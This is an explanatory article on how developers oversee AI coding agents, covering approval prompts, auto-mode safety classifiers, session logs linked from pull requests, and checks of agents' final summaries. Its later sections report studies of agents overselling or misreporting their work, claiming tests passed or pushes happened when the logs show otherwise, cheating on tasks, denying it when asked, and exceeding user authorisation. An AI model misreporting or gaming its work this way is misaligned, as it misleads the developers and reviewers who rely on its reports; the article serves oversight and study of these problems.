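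OpenAI's Auto-review sends approval requests to a second agent. In the snapshot, that agent approved 713 requests and denied seven. After the denials, the main agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720. According to OpenAI, Codex still sends approval requests to the user unless someone selects Auto-review.

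Claude Code relies on a *classifier*, a model that decides whether to allow or block a call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this auto mode as the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August. Since version 2.1.283, terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan normally start in it, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. With some exceptions, Claude Code decides about each call in this order:

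1. It applies the developer's rules, which can allow the call, block it or require a prompt.
2. It allows read-only actions and file edits inside the project.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, mainly shell commands and network requests.

Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that allows any command starting with `python`, because they would let too much bypass the classifier. The rules apply again when the developer leaves auto mode.

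In the invented session, the searches, reads and edits would run immediately. The two test runs and the formatter would go to the classifier, which would almost certainly allow them as ordinary local work. The developer would see "auto mode on" in the status bar but no prompt to approve `black src`.

Blocked calls are more visible:

| What happens in auto mode | What the developer sees | Where to find it later |
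| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier allows a call | The call in the conversation, possibly collapsed | The call and its result in the session log |
| The classifier blocks a call | A notice, usually with a label such as "[Data Exfiltration]" | The list in `/permissions`, and the denial in the conversation |
| The classifier gives no usable answer | A message under the call, such as "Not run" | The conversation, but not the list |
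| The classifier blocks 3 calls in a row or 20 in total | A normal approval prompt | The earlier blocked calls in the list |

The list of blocked calls shows the full command, and the developer can mark one for retry. Anthropic's guides call this list both "Recently blocked" and "Recently denied". The label in square brackets names the classifier's rule, which is more specific than the reason line in the manual prompt. A team can keep its own record by adding a hook (a script that Claude Code runs at a certain point) that saves the exact input of every denied call.

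Allowed calls leave less evidence of the decision, because a successful result doesn't show whether a person, a saved rule or the classifier allowed the command. Developers can record requests to the classifier in a debug file, but only if they set this up when they start Claude Code.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex keeps transcripts of Auto-review sessions by default, so a developer can later see how the reviewer handled requests. The `/approve` command lists up to ten recent denials per conversation. The developer can choose one to allow a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

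The two automatic reviewers also work from different evidence. The Codex reviewer usually receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results. Claude Code's classifier, as Anthropic described it in March, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the tool results. The Codex reviewer can therefore check whether a file name came from an actual search, but a persuasive agent or hostile text in a file could mislead it. Claude Code's classifier is less exposed to those risks, but it can't check whether the agent found a job number or made it up.

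Since 6 November 2026, developers can also use the `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting to have Claude Code deny any call that would have waited for approval and continue working. This prevents a session from stalling overnight, but several denied calls may have affected the result the developer returns to.

### Do developers read the prompts?

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of approval prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August. It interprets the later figure as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

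A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that a reviewer isn't checking requests carefully. OpenAI's automatic reviewer evaluates every request it receives and approves about 99% of them. If nearly all commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some requests. But plans are only loosely comparable to commands, because users often reject a plan just to ask for a better one and have little reason to reject a test run.

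Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Each tester worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. During the task, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

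The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. We would expect this drop if repetition wears down attention, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who clicked quickly may have reached their 50th prompt more often.

The study probably gives a poor estimate of how often developers miss dangerous commands in their own work. The testers may have been less careful because their own code and customers weren't at risk, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Still, 86% is a very high miss rate for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, and manual prompts would look reliable only if the testers' lack of personal risk explained much of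 it.

Usage data from outside the study is consistent with its findings. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the prompt-skipping mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a shell allow rule by hand, often one broad enough to permit almost any command.

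Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards off. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval prompts make people less safe by pushing them to grant full access, set overly broad rules and approve requests they don't understand.

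The argument for prompts is that they let the developer refuse a command before it runs. This matters most for commands whose effects a checkpoint can't undo, such as deployments, force pushes and record deletions. The developer may also have information the classifier lacks, for instance that a colleague is using the test database.

The classifier can't fully replace that judgement. In Anthropic's March evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user authorised. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

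Very few people can keep up that kind of review in a long session. By a rough estimate from the studies of agent sessions, the longest 1% contain about 650 shell commands or more. Claude Code would run some of these without a prompt because they are read-only, but the rest could easily exceed 50 prompts, after which the testers caught one dangerous command in twenty.

Prompts are therefore most useful when they are rare and reserved for important actions. Claude Code supports this through *ask rules*, which force a prompt even in auto mode. A developer can require a prompt for `git push` and let the classifier handle the tests and the formatter. The rule matches the command as Claude usually writes it, so a push written differently may not trigger the prompt. For a stricter check, Anthropic suggests a hook that inspects the full command.

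With fewer prompts, developers also learn less about the session as it happens. In Manual mode, the prompts in the invented session show `pytest`, then `black src`, then `pytest tests/test_dates.py`. They don't show the failed test, because each prompt appears before its command runs, but a developer who reads them can notice that the agent ran the formatter after the full test run and then tested only one file. In auto mode, all three commands run without a prompt and may end up hidden behind a collapsed line. The classifier isn't meant to flag the limited testing, since its job is to stop dangerous actions.

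## What can a reviewer see when a cloud agent opens a pull request?

The person deciding whether to merge a cloud agent's pull request may be a colleague who never saw the original request. To check how the agent worked, that reviewer needs a way to get from the pull request to the session log and permission to open it.

### A Copilot task from assignment to merge

Suppose the date bug from the invented session is now an *issue* (a bug report or request on the project's GitHub page), and a developer assigns it to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Richards and colleagues found that 18.0% of sessions on GitHub's cloud platform began with an assigned issue and 29.5% began with a comment on a pull request, so many sessions follow up on existing work.

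The new session appears in the developer's list. According to GitHub, clicking it opens the log and an overview of the agent's progress, token usage and session length. Colleagues can find the session in the "All sessions" view on the repository's Agents tab.

The log begins before the agent does any work. GitHub first copies the repository to a fresh machine and starts the firewall if it is enabled. Since 19 March 2026, the log has shown when these steps start and finish, as well as the output of any setup steps that the project defines in `copilot-setup-steps.yml`. Before that, according to GitHub, developers had to look for this output in the detailed logs of GitHub Actions, the service that runs the session. The output can help a reviewer see, for instance, that the agent never ran a test because pytest failed to install.

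After the setup, the agent's reasoning and tool calls appear in the log. GitHub says the developer can follow them live on its website, in a terminal or in Raycast, a launcher program for Mac and Windows. If Copilot gives part of the task to a subagent, the log collapses that activity and shows only what the subagent is currently working on.

The developer can also type a correction, which Copilot acts on after finishing its current tool call. In the invented session, if the developer typed "don't reformat other files" during the test run in call 8, Copilot would receive it before running the formatter in call 10.

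When Copilot finishes, it requests a review. The pull request contains the changes to all four files. Copilot is the author of the commits, and the developer who assigned the issue is the co-author. Copilot's commits are signed, so GitHub labels them "Verified". The label is evidence of a commit's origin, but a hurried reviewer could think it means somebody has checked the code.

If the reviewer asks Copilot for a change, a second session starts, with its own log. The dataset of Richards and colleagues contains 635,886 sessions for 363,624 tasks, about 1.75 per task. After the merge, someone who wants to know why a line changed may have to choose among several logs.

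### From a puzzling line to the right log

On 20 March 2026, GitHub made that choice much easier by adding a line called `Agent-Logs-Url` to the agent's commit messages. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes it as a permanent link to the full session logs, for use in code review and later audits. (The cloud agent was still called "Copilot coding agent" then.) For the date fix, the message would look roughly like this:

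```text
Fix day and month order in parse_date

Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session log)
Co-authored-by: (the developer who assigned the issue)
```

Suppose a colleague notices `day_first=True` in `src/dates.py` six months later and wonders why the code doesn't use `None`, which lets the parser work out the order of day and month. The diff doesn't show why, because it contains only the change from `False` to `True`.

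The colleague runs `git blame`, which lists the commit that last changed each line of a file, and finds the link in that commit's message. The log shows that the agent tried `None` in call 7, a test failed in call 8, and the agent changed the value to `True` in call 9. The colleague can then look at the failing test before trying `None`, the obvious alternative, again.

The link is just as useful for the three reformatted files. A reviewer may wonder why a date fix changes the spacing in `src/export.py`. The log shows that the agent ran a formatter with `black src`, so the reviewer can ask for the formatting changes in a separate pull request.

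The link leads to the whole session, though, not to the tool call that changed the line. This hardly matters in a session with 12 calls, but a reviewer may need a while to find the right step among several hundred. GitHub has a feature that answers plain-language questions about past sessions, but people can use it only for sessions they started themselves, so other reviewers have to read the log.

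Teams also need to keep the link when they merge. Many squash a pull request's commits into one and write a new commit message. If the new message leaves out the `Agent-Logs-Url` line, `git blame` leads to a commit without the link.

A reviewer can also use the pull request's number to print the session log in a terminal, according to GitHub's *gh agent-task view*. For pull request 123, the command is `gh agent-task view 123 --log`. This should also help with older commits, whose messages don't have the link.

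### How much of the log is on GitHub's page?

According to Richards and colleagues, GitHub's website shows reviewers an abridged version of the log that GitHub stores. Their dataset, AgentLogs, contains the underlying records, including the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, the token usage of each step, and every tool call with its arguments and result.

The dataset covers 40,565 public GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, from May 2025 to September 2026. Sessions with a non-empty log average 45.6 tool calls. File operations such as viewing, editing and searching make up 39.9% of all calls, and shell operations make up 37.4%. Most of the rest are for setup and progress updates.

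By these figures, an average session has about 17 shell calls. An abridged log is most likely to be a problem for these calls because the reviewer needs their output, whereas for a file edit the reviewer already has the diff.

A Copilot cloud task averages about 78 calls across all its sessions, well above the average that Liu and colleagues found for conversations in Microsoft's editors.

Getting the complete record takes some technical skill. Richards and colleagues downloaded the logs through an undocumented part of GitHub's API. Few reviewers will do that for a date fix, so most will see only what they can expand on the page or print with GitHub's terminal command.

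Some sessions may have no log to read. Richards and colleagues kept sessions in their dataset even when they couldn't find the logs, and their averages imply that about 11,000 sessions, or nearly 2%, have no log entries there.

By default, anyone with access to a repository can see the logs of its Copilot cloud sessions, so the logs for public repositories are public. This allowed Richards and colleagues to collect them without asking the developers to opt in.

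This openness lets volunteers on open-source projects check an agent's work without special access. But it also makes public the developer's prompts and whatever the agent's commands print, which could include a password. The full record may contain output that the web page leaves out, so checking only the page could miss a leaked password.

### What does such a log read like?

*Autonomous coding agents* (2025), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, reproduces and comments on the log of a Codex cloud task. A technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks ran the task in the spring of 2025, so Codex will look different today. The log is still a good example because the agent took a great many steps to make a small change.

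A developer asked the agent to fix labels in an internal web application, for example by changing "Client-Research" to "Client Research" and "DeliveryManagement" to "Delivery Management". The agent's log has almost 100 entries, each with a short message and usually a command. About 60 come before the agent starts changing the application's code.

| What the agent did | What a reader of the log can learn |
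| --- | --- |
| Spent the first 17 entries on instructions and the README, looking for `AGENTS.md` when the file was called `AGENT.md` | The project should rename the file |
| Searched for words like "human readable" and ran into masses of irrelevant results three times | The search was clumsy but did no harm |
| Found `toReadableText`, a function that already did most of the job | The agent reused existing code |
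| Wrote "Let's check tests!" and then didn't check any | A stated intention isn't evidence of an action |
| Removed some files belonging to Yarn, the tool that runs the tests | The test command later failed because it needed those files |
| Ran the tests another way and wrote that they "failed due to case differences" | The new code might have broken something |
| Ended by blaming "environment issues" for the failed tests | This explanation conflicts with the earlier one |

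When the pull request was ready, two tests were failing because of the agent's change. The developer thought the agent could easily have fixed them if it had known they were failing. The message about case differences suggests that the agent had seen some sign of the failures. The agent then tried to set up the Python part of the project, which had nothing to do with the labels, and gave up on testing.

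A reviewer who read only the last entry would probably blame the cloud machine. The earlier entries give a reason to rerun the tests before accepting that explanation. But they are not a complete account of the agent's thinking. The developer was sure the messages were only summaries, because they were much too short to contain all of it.

The log also helps a reviewer judge a solution that looks good. The developer ran the same request three times in Codex, once in Google's cloud agent Jules and twice in Claude Code on a local machine. The agent found `toReadableText` in only two of the six runs. In the other four, it wrote a new function that duplicated existing code. In the diff, a duplicate looks like an ordinary new function. The log shows which words the agent searched for, so a reviewer can tell whether it looked for existing code.

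Many projects automatically run all their tests on every pull request, a practice called *continuous integration* (CI). A CI result is a better guide than any log to whether the code works now, because it doesn't depend on which tests the agent chose to run.

But some cloud agents also respond to CI failures, so a reviewer may first see a pull request after several repairs. Cursor's *Capabilities* describes agents that automatically try to fix CI failures on their own pull requests and stop after ten follow-ups. Passing checks could follow one good fix or a series of guesses, and the reviewer could tell which from the log.

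### Can the reviewer open the session behind other agents' work?

In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the agent pushes a branch to GitHub and the developer clicks Create PR. Claude Code then opens a pull request with a generated title and description, according to Anthropic. The commits and the pull request also include a link to the session on claude.ai, according to VelvetShark's *TIL* (updated in November 2026).

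Developers can remove this link with Claude Code's `attribution.sessionUrl` setting. They can also remove it by accident if they follow VelvetShark's post for people who don't want Claude listed as a co-author. The post recommends the shorter setting `"attribution": false`, which turns off all attribution, apparently including the session link. If someone commits that setting to the repository, it applies to everyone who uses Claude Code there. A team that wants traceable changes can remove only the co-author line.

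Who can open a link to a session depends on the account's plan and the session's visibility setting, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*. On Team and Enterprise plans, a session is either private or visible to the organization, and by default Claude Code checks that the reader has access to the repository. On Pro and Max plans, a session is either private or visible to anyone signed in to claude.ai, and Claude Code doesn't check repository access by default.

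Pro and Max users who contribute to a public project can therefore keep the session private, which makes the link useless to the project's reviewers, or make it public. Anthropic advises checking the whole conversation for passwords and private code before making it public. Copilot avoids this problem by letting anyone who can read the repository read the log, but the developer then has less control over who sees it.

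Reviewers who can open a Claude session are better off reading it in the browser or the mobile app. According to Anthropic, the original messages remain there after compaction, but a developer who moves the session to a terminal gets only the summary of the earlier part.

The session page also has its own diff view, which doesn't always match the pull request. Until Claude pushes its work, the view's file list leaves out changes made by shell commands, just as the turn views in the terminal do. A developer who approves the change before the push could later find changes in the pull request that the diff view didn't list.

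Claude can also respond to review comments on a pull request. Its replies on GitHub appear under the developer's username, labeled as coming from Claude Code. If it pushes a fix, it explains the change in the session, so a reviewer who can't open the session may see the new commit without the explanation.

With Codex, the link to the session may be outside the pull request. According to Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Task Application* (2026), if a developer starts a task from Slack, Codex replies there with a link to the task when it finishes. A reviewer on GitHub may not be in that Slack conversation. OpenAI's *Codex web* says that Codex can create pull requests from its work but doesn't mention a link back to the task.

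Cursor puts more emphasis on the evidence it attaches to the pull request. It also has a diagnostics server that lets an agent fetch the transcripts of cloud runs, including tool calls "when available". Team administrators can fetch transcripts from across the team, for repositories they can already access, but everyone else can fetch only their own. A reviewer who isn't an administrator therefore can't use this server to see how a colleague's agent produced a change.

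The table summarises what the companies' guides and the other sources establish. Most of the guides are undated, and the sharing rules for Claude Code come from the older guide.

| Agent | Link from the pull request to the session | Who can read the session | Command output | Screenshots or video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot cloud agent | Yes, in each commit message | Anyone with access to the repository | Abridged on the web page, complete in the underlying record | None mentioned in GitHub's guide to sessions |
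| Claude Code in the cloud | Yes, unless the developer turns it off | The owner, and others if the owner shares it | In the conversation, though the guides don't say how much of it | The quickstart describes only a generated title and description |
| Codex cloud | Not mentioned in *Codex web*, though Slack replies link to the task | Not covered in *Codex web* | The 2025 log had commands and at least some output | Not mentioned in *Codex web* |
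| Cursor cloud agents | *Capabilities* describes attached evidence, not a session link | Through the diagnostics server, the owner and some administrators | In the transcript, when available | Yes, and the developer can choose to embed them in the description |

Copilot's arrangement is the most useful for a reviewer who wasn't involved in the task, because the link is in the commit itself and everyone who can see the code can open it. Its main weakness is that the linked page is abridged.

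### Are screenshots and videos good evidence?

Cursor's cloud agents can use a mouse and keyboard on a remote machine with a full desktop. An agent that changes a web page can start the application, open it in a browser, click through it and record the result. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* presents the agent's videos, screenshots and logs as a way for reviewers to check what it built before they read the diff.

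In the Codex example, a screenshot would show whether the label fix worked, because the developer wanted "Client Research" to appear on the page. It would not show the two broken tests. A reviewer could easily give the screenshot too much weight, because it would show only the part of the task that worked.

Videos can show more, such as whether a menu opens or a form accepts a date, but the agent still chooses what to click. If it tests the date field with 25/04/2026, the recording looks fine but proves very little, because there is no 25th month, so the parser can hardly confuse the day with the month. A reviewer who knows about that bug would try 03/04/2026, which is a valid date in either order.

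Cursor lets people do that kind of check by taking control of the agent's remote desktop, where they can try the changed application without copying the branch to their own machine. This gives better evidence than a recording because the person chooses what to test, but it takes more time and requires access to the agent's machine.

Embedding the recordings in the pull request also creates a privacy problem. GitHub needs a public address for each image it displays, so Cursor uses long addresses that are practically impossible to guess, but anyone who has one can view the file without signing in. A video of an unreleased feature in a private repository could reach people who have no access to the code. Cursor makes embedding optional and notes that GitHub used public addresses for all attachments until May 2023.

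Other products attach such evidence automatically. According to Warp's *Screenshots and videos in pull requests*, its cloud agents add their screenshots and recordings to the description whenever they open or update a pull request, with a limit of ten screenshots. The limit is sensible because a reviewer won't study 60 pictures, but some steps of a long test may be missing.

The agent's screenshots and videos don't always reach the reviewer. In the forum thread *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, one user could see that the agent had saved them on its machine, but they never appeared on the pull request, even after the user changed the setting for what to post.

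Another post in *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR* describes several faults in Cursor's web interface. Some summaries had broken links, an unprocessed tag or just the name of a video file where the recording should have been. Readers could at least see that something had gone wrong. In other cases, the agent said it had recorded a video or taken a screenshot, but the summary had nothing in its place.

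Such a claim is hard for a reviewer to interpret, because the upload may have failed or the agent may never have made the recording. Cursor's record of a run includes an event for each artifact the agent uploads, so someone with access to the run can check whether a file was uploaded. If the event is missing, the transcript may still show whether the agent started a recording.

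## Does the agent's final summary match what it ran and tested?

An agent can write "All tests pass" whether or not it ran all the tests. To check that claim in the invented session, a developer needs to know each test run's command, exit code and scope (which of the project's tests it covered), and whether the agent changed any files afterwards.

| | Call 8 | Call 11 | What "All tests pass" requires |
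| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command | `pytest` | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | `pytest` |
| Scope | 212 tests | 18 tests | 212 tests |
| Exit code | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Files changed afterwards | Four | None | None |

The exit code is the quickest of these facts to read, but it can mislead. Pytest returns 0 even if it skips some tests, as long as the others pass. An agent may also shorten the output with a command like `pytest | tail -3`, which prints only the last three lines. The shell then normally returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even if tests failed.

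Developers usually have to look beyond the final message to see what the agent ran and tested. In a terminal agent, they have to expand the test call, and in VS Code they have to open a summary row in the chat. For a cloud agent, this information is in the session log, and the pull request page may also show CI results.

The model normally receives much more test output than the one line Claude Code shows the developer or the five lines shown by older Codex code. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* (as of May 2026) lets Codex store up to 12,000 tokens from each tool result, or very roughly 40,000 characters. This is an example value, and Codex uses the model's default if the developer doesn't set one. Pytest's output for 212 tests would normally fit easily within that limit, but output with a line for each of several thousand tests might not, and then the model could miss a failure too.

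In the invented session, the model wrote an inaccurate summary even though it had almost certainly received the line "1 failed, 211 passed".

### How much of a session does the summary mention?

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final summaries with their session logs in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls.

Baumann and colleagues collect the SWE-chat sessions through Entire, which links each session to the resulting commits. An earlier release had about 6,000 sessions, the same size as the dataset Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. The current release is about three times as large. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's dataset, so their results mostly describe that product.

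Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took the agent's last message in each session and had a language model split it into separate claims, such as "I edited the config file". They then matched each claim to at most one tool call. Simple rules handled many of the claims that named a file or command, and a second model step handled the rest. *Omission* is the share of tool calls that no claim matches:

Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim in R matches a}| / |L|

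L is the list of tool calls in the log, R is the final summary, a is a single call, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Omission is 0 if the summary mentions every call and 1 if it mentions none. In the invented session, "All tests pass" is one claim and can match at most one of the 12 calls, so omission is at least 1 − 1/12, about 0.92.

Real summaries scored about the same. Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a usable summary and a log, so the average summary mentioned about one tool call in eleven. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median summary made four claims.

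Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the summary. They gave a model only the summary and asked it to list the agent's actions by type, such as reading, writing or executing. They scored each list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of logged actions that the list covered. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the mean was 0.202.

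Omissions from the final summary are a very weak sign of whether the agent did good work. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, after adjusting for factors such as the number of tool calls.

### Does a summary have to leave this much out?

A summary has to be shorter than the log, so it has to leave something out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept this, but argue that what matters is how much shorter it is and what it omits. Their scores depend so heavily on length, though, that the need to omit something is a stronger objection than they allow.

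Four claims can match at most four calls, so omission in a session with 59 calls can't fall below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The median omission in the study was 0.949, which is what three matched calls out of 59 would give.

The reconstruction score has a similar ceiling. A model that correctly lists four actions from a log of 59 actions gets an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13. The study's median was 0.143. These calculations are rough because they combine medians, but they suggest that both results mainly reflect the length of the summaries. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich avoid a length-sensitive score for this reason in another part of the study. There, they found that when the agent departs from its stated plan, summaries drift towards the plan.

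Omission also gives every call equal weight, so reading a configuration file counts as much as running the tests. This can make a worse summary score better:

| Possible summary of the invented session | Calls it can match | Omission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "All tests pass." | 1 | 0.92 |
| "I searched for `parse_date` and `day_first`, and read `test_dates.py`, `dates.py`, `locales.py` and `pyproject.toml`. All tests pass." | 7 | 0.42 |
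| "I fixed the date order in `dates.py` and ran `black src`, which reformatted three other files. The 18 date tests pass. I haven't rerun the full suite, which had one failure before the last edit." | 4 | 0.67 |

The summary that lists every search and file read omits the fewest calls, but it repeats the false claim "All tests pass". The summary that discloses the partial test run omits two-thirds of the calls and still contains nearly everything a reviewer needs. It is about 35 words long, so a summary can be brief without making the false claim.

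A summary can also be short and accurate but hard to understand. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) found that recent models overuse constructions that people find difficult to process, including in coding sessions. One example, from Claude Opus 5, is "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". This probably means that each test failed on the old code, which is evidence that the tests detect the bug. A developer in a hurry could take "red" to mean that the tests are failing now. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of these constructions than Opus 5 on nearly every measure.

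### Claims that the log doesn't support

A low omission score wouldn't show that a summary is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore also compared 99 claims with the session logs by hand. Five of them show the range:

| Claim in the summary | Tool calls in the log | Supported? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "All tests pass." | File reads and text searches through the test files, but no test run | No |
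| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits, `git diff` and `git status`, but no `git push` | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspect a CI run, then more file reads, but no command that creates a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | The command that posts the comment | Yes |

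The "All tests pass" in this table is worse than the one in the invented session, because here the agent ran no tests, while there it ran some. A developer could also easily miss this in a quick check, because searching the log for "test" would find several commands that mention test files, and the developer would have to read them to notice that none runs a test.

Other unsupported claims contained precise numbers, such as "added 62 new tests", when the log had only a few edits and a commit. A precise number makes a summary look carefully checked, so it may be more misleading than a vague claim.

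A claim can be true even when the log gives the developer no reason to believe it. Pull request 117 may have existed since an earlier session, and the tests in the first example may well pass.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model check claims against the logs across the whole dataset. The model judged 35.3% of claims unsupported, but that figure is too unreliable to draw conclusions from because the check failed validation. Of the 99 claims in the hand-checked sample, the model found support for 66, while the human check found support for only 36. The two agreed on 55 claims.

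Two checkers who guess will sometimes agree, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and here it was 0.185. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent, so they call 35.3% a lower bound, though this assumes the model makes similar errors on the other claims.

The hand check doesn't provide a reliable rate either. It found no support for 63 of the 99 claims, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sampled only claims that the simple rules couldn't settle, and they drew from each of the model's verdict categories. This sample can test whether the model's verdicts are reliable, but it doesn't represent summaries in general.

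### How often do agents overstate their results?

The research group Transluce tried to measure this by giving more detailed instructions to the model that judges the sessions. Its *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) defines *overselling* as making the work seem better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. This counts as overselling only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report.

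"All tests pass" in the invented session would almost certainly qualify. Adding a general warning such as "let me know if you hit issues" wouldn't change that, because Transluce accepts a caveat only if it names the specific gap, as "I haven't rerun the full suite" does.

Transluce also gives an example of accurate reporting. An agent ran a project's tests and reported that all 256 passed, with 8 integration tests deselected (left out of the run). Both numbers match a single line of the test program's output, so a developer can check the result and its scope there.

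Transluce reports that the judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, but in only 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. The judge classified 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions as severe, for example because the agent had invented a record of checks that never took place.

Transluce's 34.7% includes any session in which the agent oversells its work at any point, even about a minor matter or in a claim that it later corrects, so it is not the share of false final summaries. Transluce concentrated its checks on the severe cases, so the total is less certain than the severe share. The large gap between the two groups of sessions suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agent, for what and with which model. Most of the SWE-chat sessions ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is several versions old, and newer models may do better.

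*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used developers' reactions instead. It covers 20,574 sessions from editor and terminal agents, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, so the studies partly overlap. A model searched the sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work.

In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. For example, an agent might say a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it hadn't. The share was 20.36% for editor agents and 26.66% for terminal agents. These are shares of the problems developers raised, not of all sessions or summaries.

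The method misses every false report that the developer believed. If the developer in the invented session reads "All tests pass" and closes the terminal, the conversation contains no objection to count. The method also misses cases where the developer notices the problem and fixes it without telling the agent. Convincing false summaries are therefore especially likely to be missing from the data.

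Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of episodes per developer message fell over the same period, so agents didn't necessarily misreport their work more often. The growth wasn't statistically significant within editor sessions or terminal sessions alone. Some of it may reflect the increasing number of terminal sessions in the data, since misreporting is more common there.

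Still, Tang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for a real shift. Model developers can easily reward code that passes tests, but they have a harder time measuring whether an agent describes its work honestly. Coding mistakes would then decline faster than misleading reports.

Agents may also cheat on a task, which makes an independent check more important. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave cheating rates of 0.8% of test runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the five models that cheated in a British government test wouldn't admit it when asked.

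### What does a citation in the summary prove?

When OpenAI introduced Codex as a cloud agent in May 2025, it tried to make summaries easier to check by training the model, codex-1, to cite the files it had changed and the terminal commands it had run. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), each citation linked to the file or command, so users could verify results such as test runs.

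*System Prompt of Codex*, a third party's copy of the agent's instructions from that time, describes a terminal citation as an identifier for a piece of output plus the relevant line numbers. When Codex prepared a pull request, it had to use these citations in the part of its final message about testing. The instructions kept them out of the pull request description, so a reviewer who saw only the GitHub page didn't see them.

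If the agent in the invented session had cited evidence for "All tests pass", the only successful test output it could have cited was from call 11. A developer who followed the link would see "18 passed" and might remember that the project has 212 tests. The citation would let the developer find the error with one click instead of searching the log.

A citation that links to real output proves that the output appeared during the session. It leaves several other questions open:

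- **Scope:** The cited line may contain the number of tests that passed but not the command, so the developer may have to look further up to find out what the agent ran.
- **Selection:** The model chooses what to cite. It can cite the successful run in call 11 and leave out the failure in call 8.
- **Timing:** The agent may have changed the code after the cited run.
- **Adequacy:** If the agent had changed the date test to expect 4 March, it could correctly cite "212 passed" while the bug remained.

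The copied instructions addressed timing and scope more directly. If a project's `AGENTS.md` file listed checks, Codex had to run all of them after its last code change, even for a simple edit. If that list included `pytest`, the agent in the invented session would have had to rerun all 212 tests after the formatter. A model doesn't always follow its instructions, so the developer would still need to check that the agent reran the tests.

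OpenAI also trained codex-1 to report when it couldn't complete a task. In early tests, the model often reported completing impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. OpenAI then penalised it during training for reporting results that didn't match its actions. On artificial tasks with problems such as missing files, the agent correctly reported that it couldn't finish in 85% of cases, up from 15%.

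This is a large improvement, although OpenAI measured it on its own test. That test uses tasks the agent can't complete, whereas the agent in the invented session probably fixed the bug and overstated how well it had tested the fix. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described overselling as less of a problem in Codex, but that is one user's impression, based largely on unusually difficult tasks.

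It is unclear whether Codex cloud still adds these citations, because the evidence for them dates from 2025 and OpenAI has since moved Codex to newer models. In its June 2026 manual, OpenAI suggests that developers who use Codex in the terminal ask it to run "the smallest relevant test suite" after a fix and report the commands and results. Developers probably can't count on getting this information without asking, at least in the terminal.

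The request is still worth making. In the invented session, it should produce a report that `pytest tests/test_dates.py` passed 18 tests, which is much better than "All tests pass". But the model would write that report too, so without a link the developer would have to find the output to confirm it. Asking for the smallest relevant suite also means the other 194 tests probably won't run.

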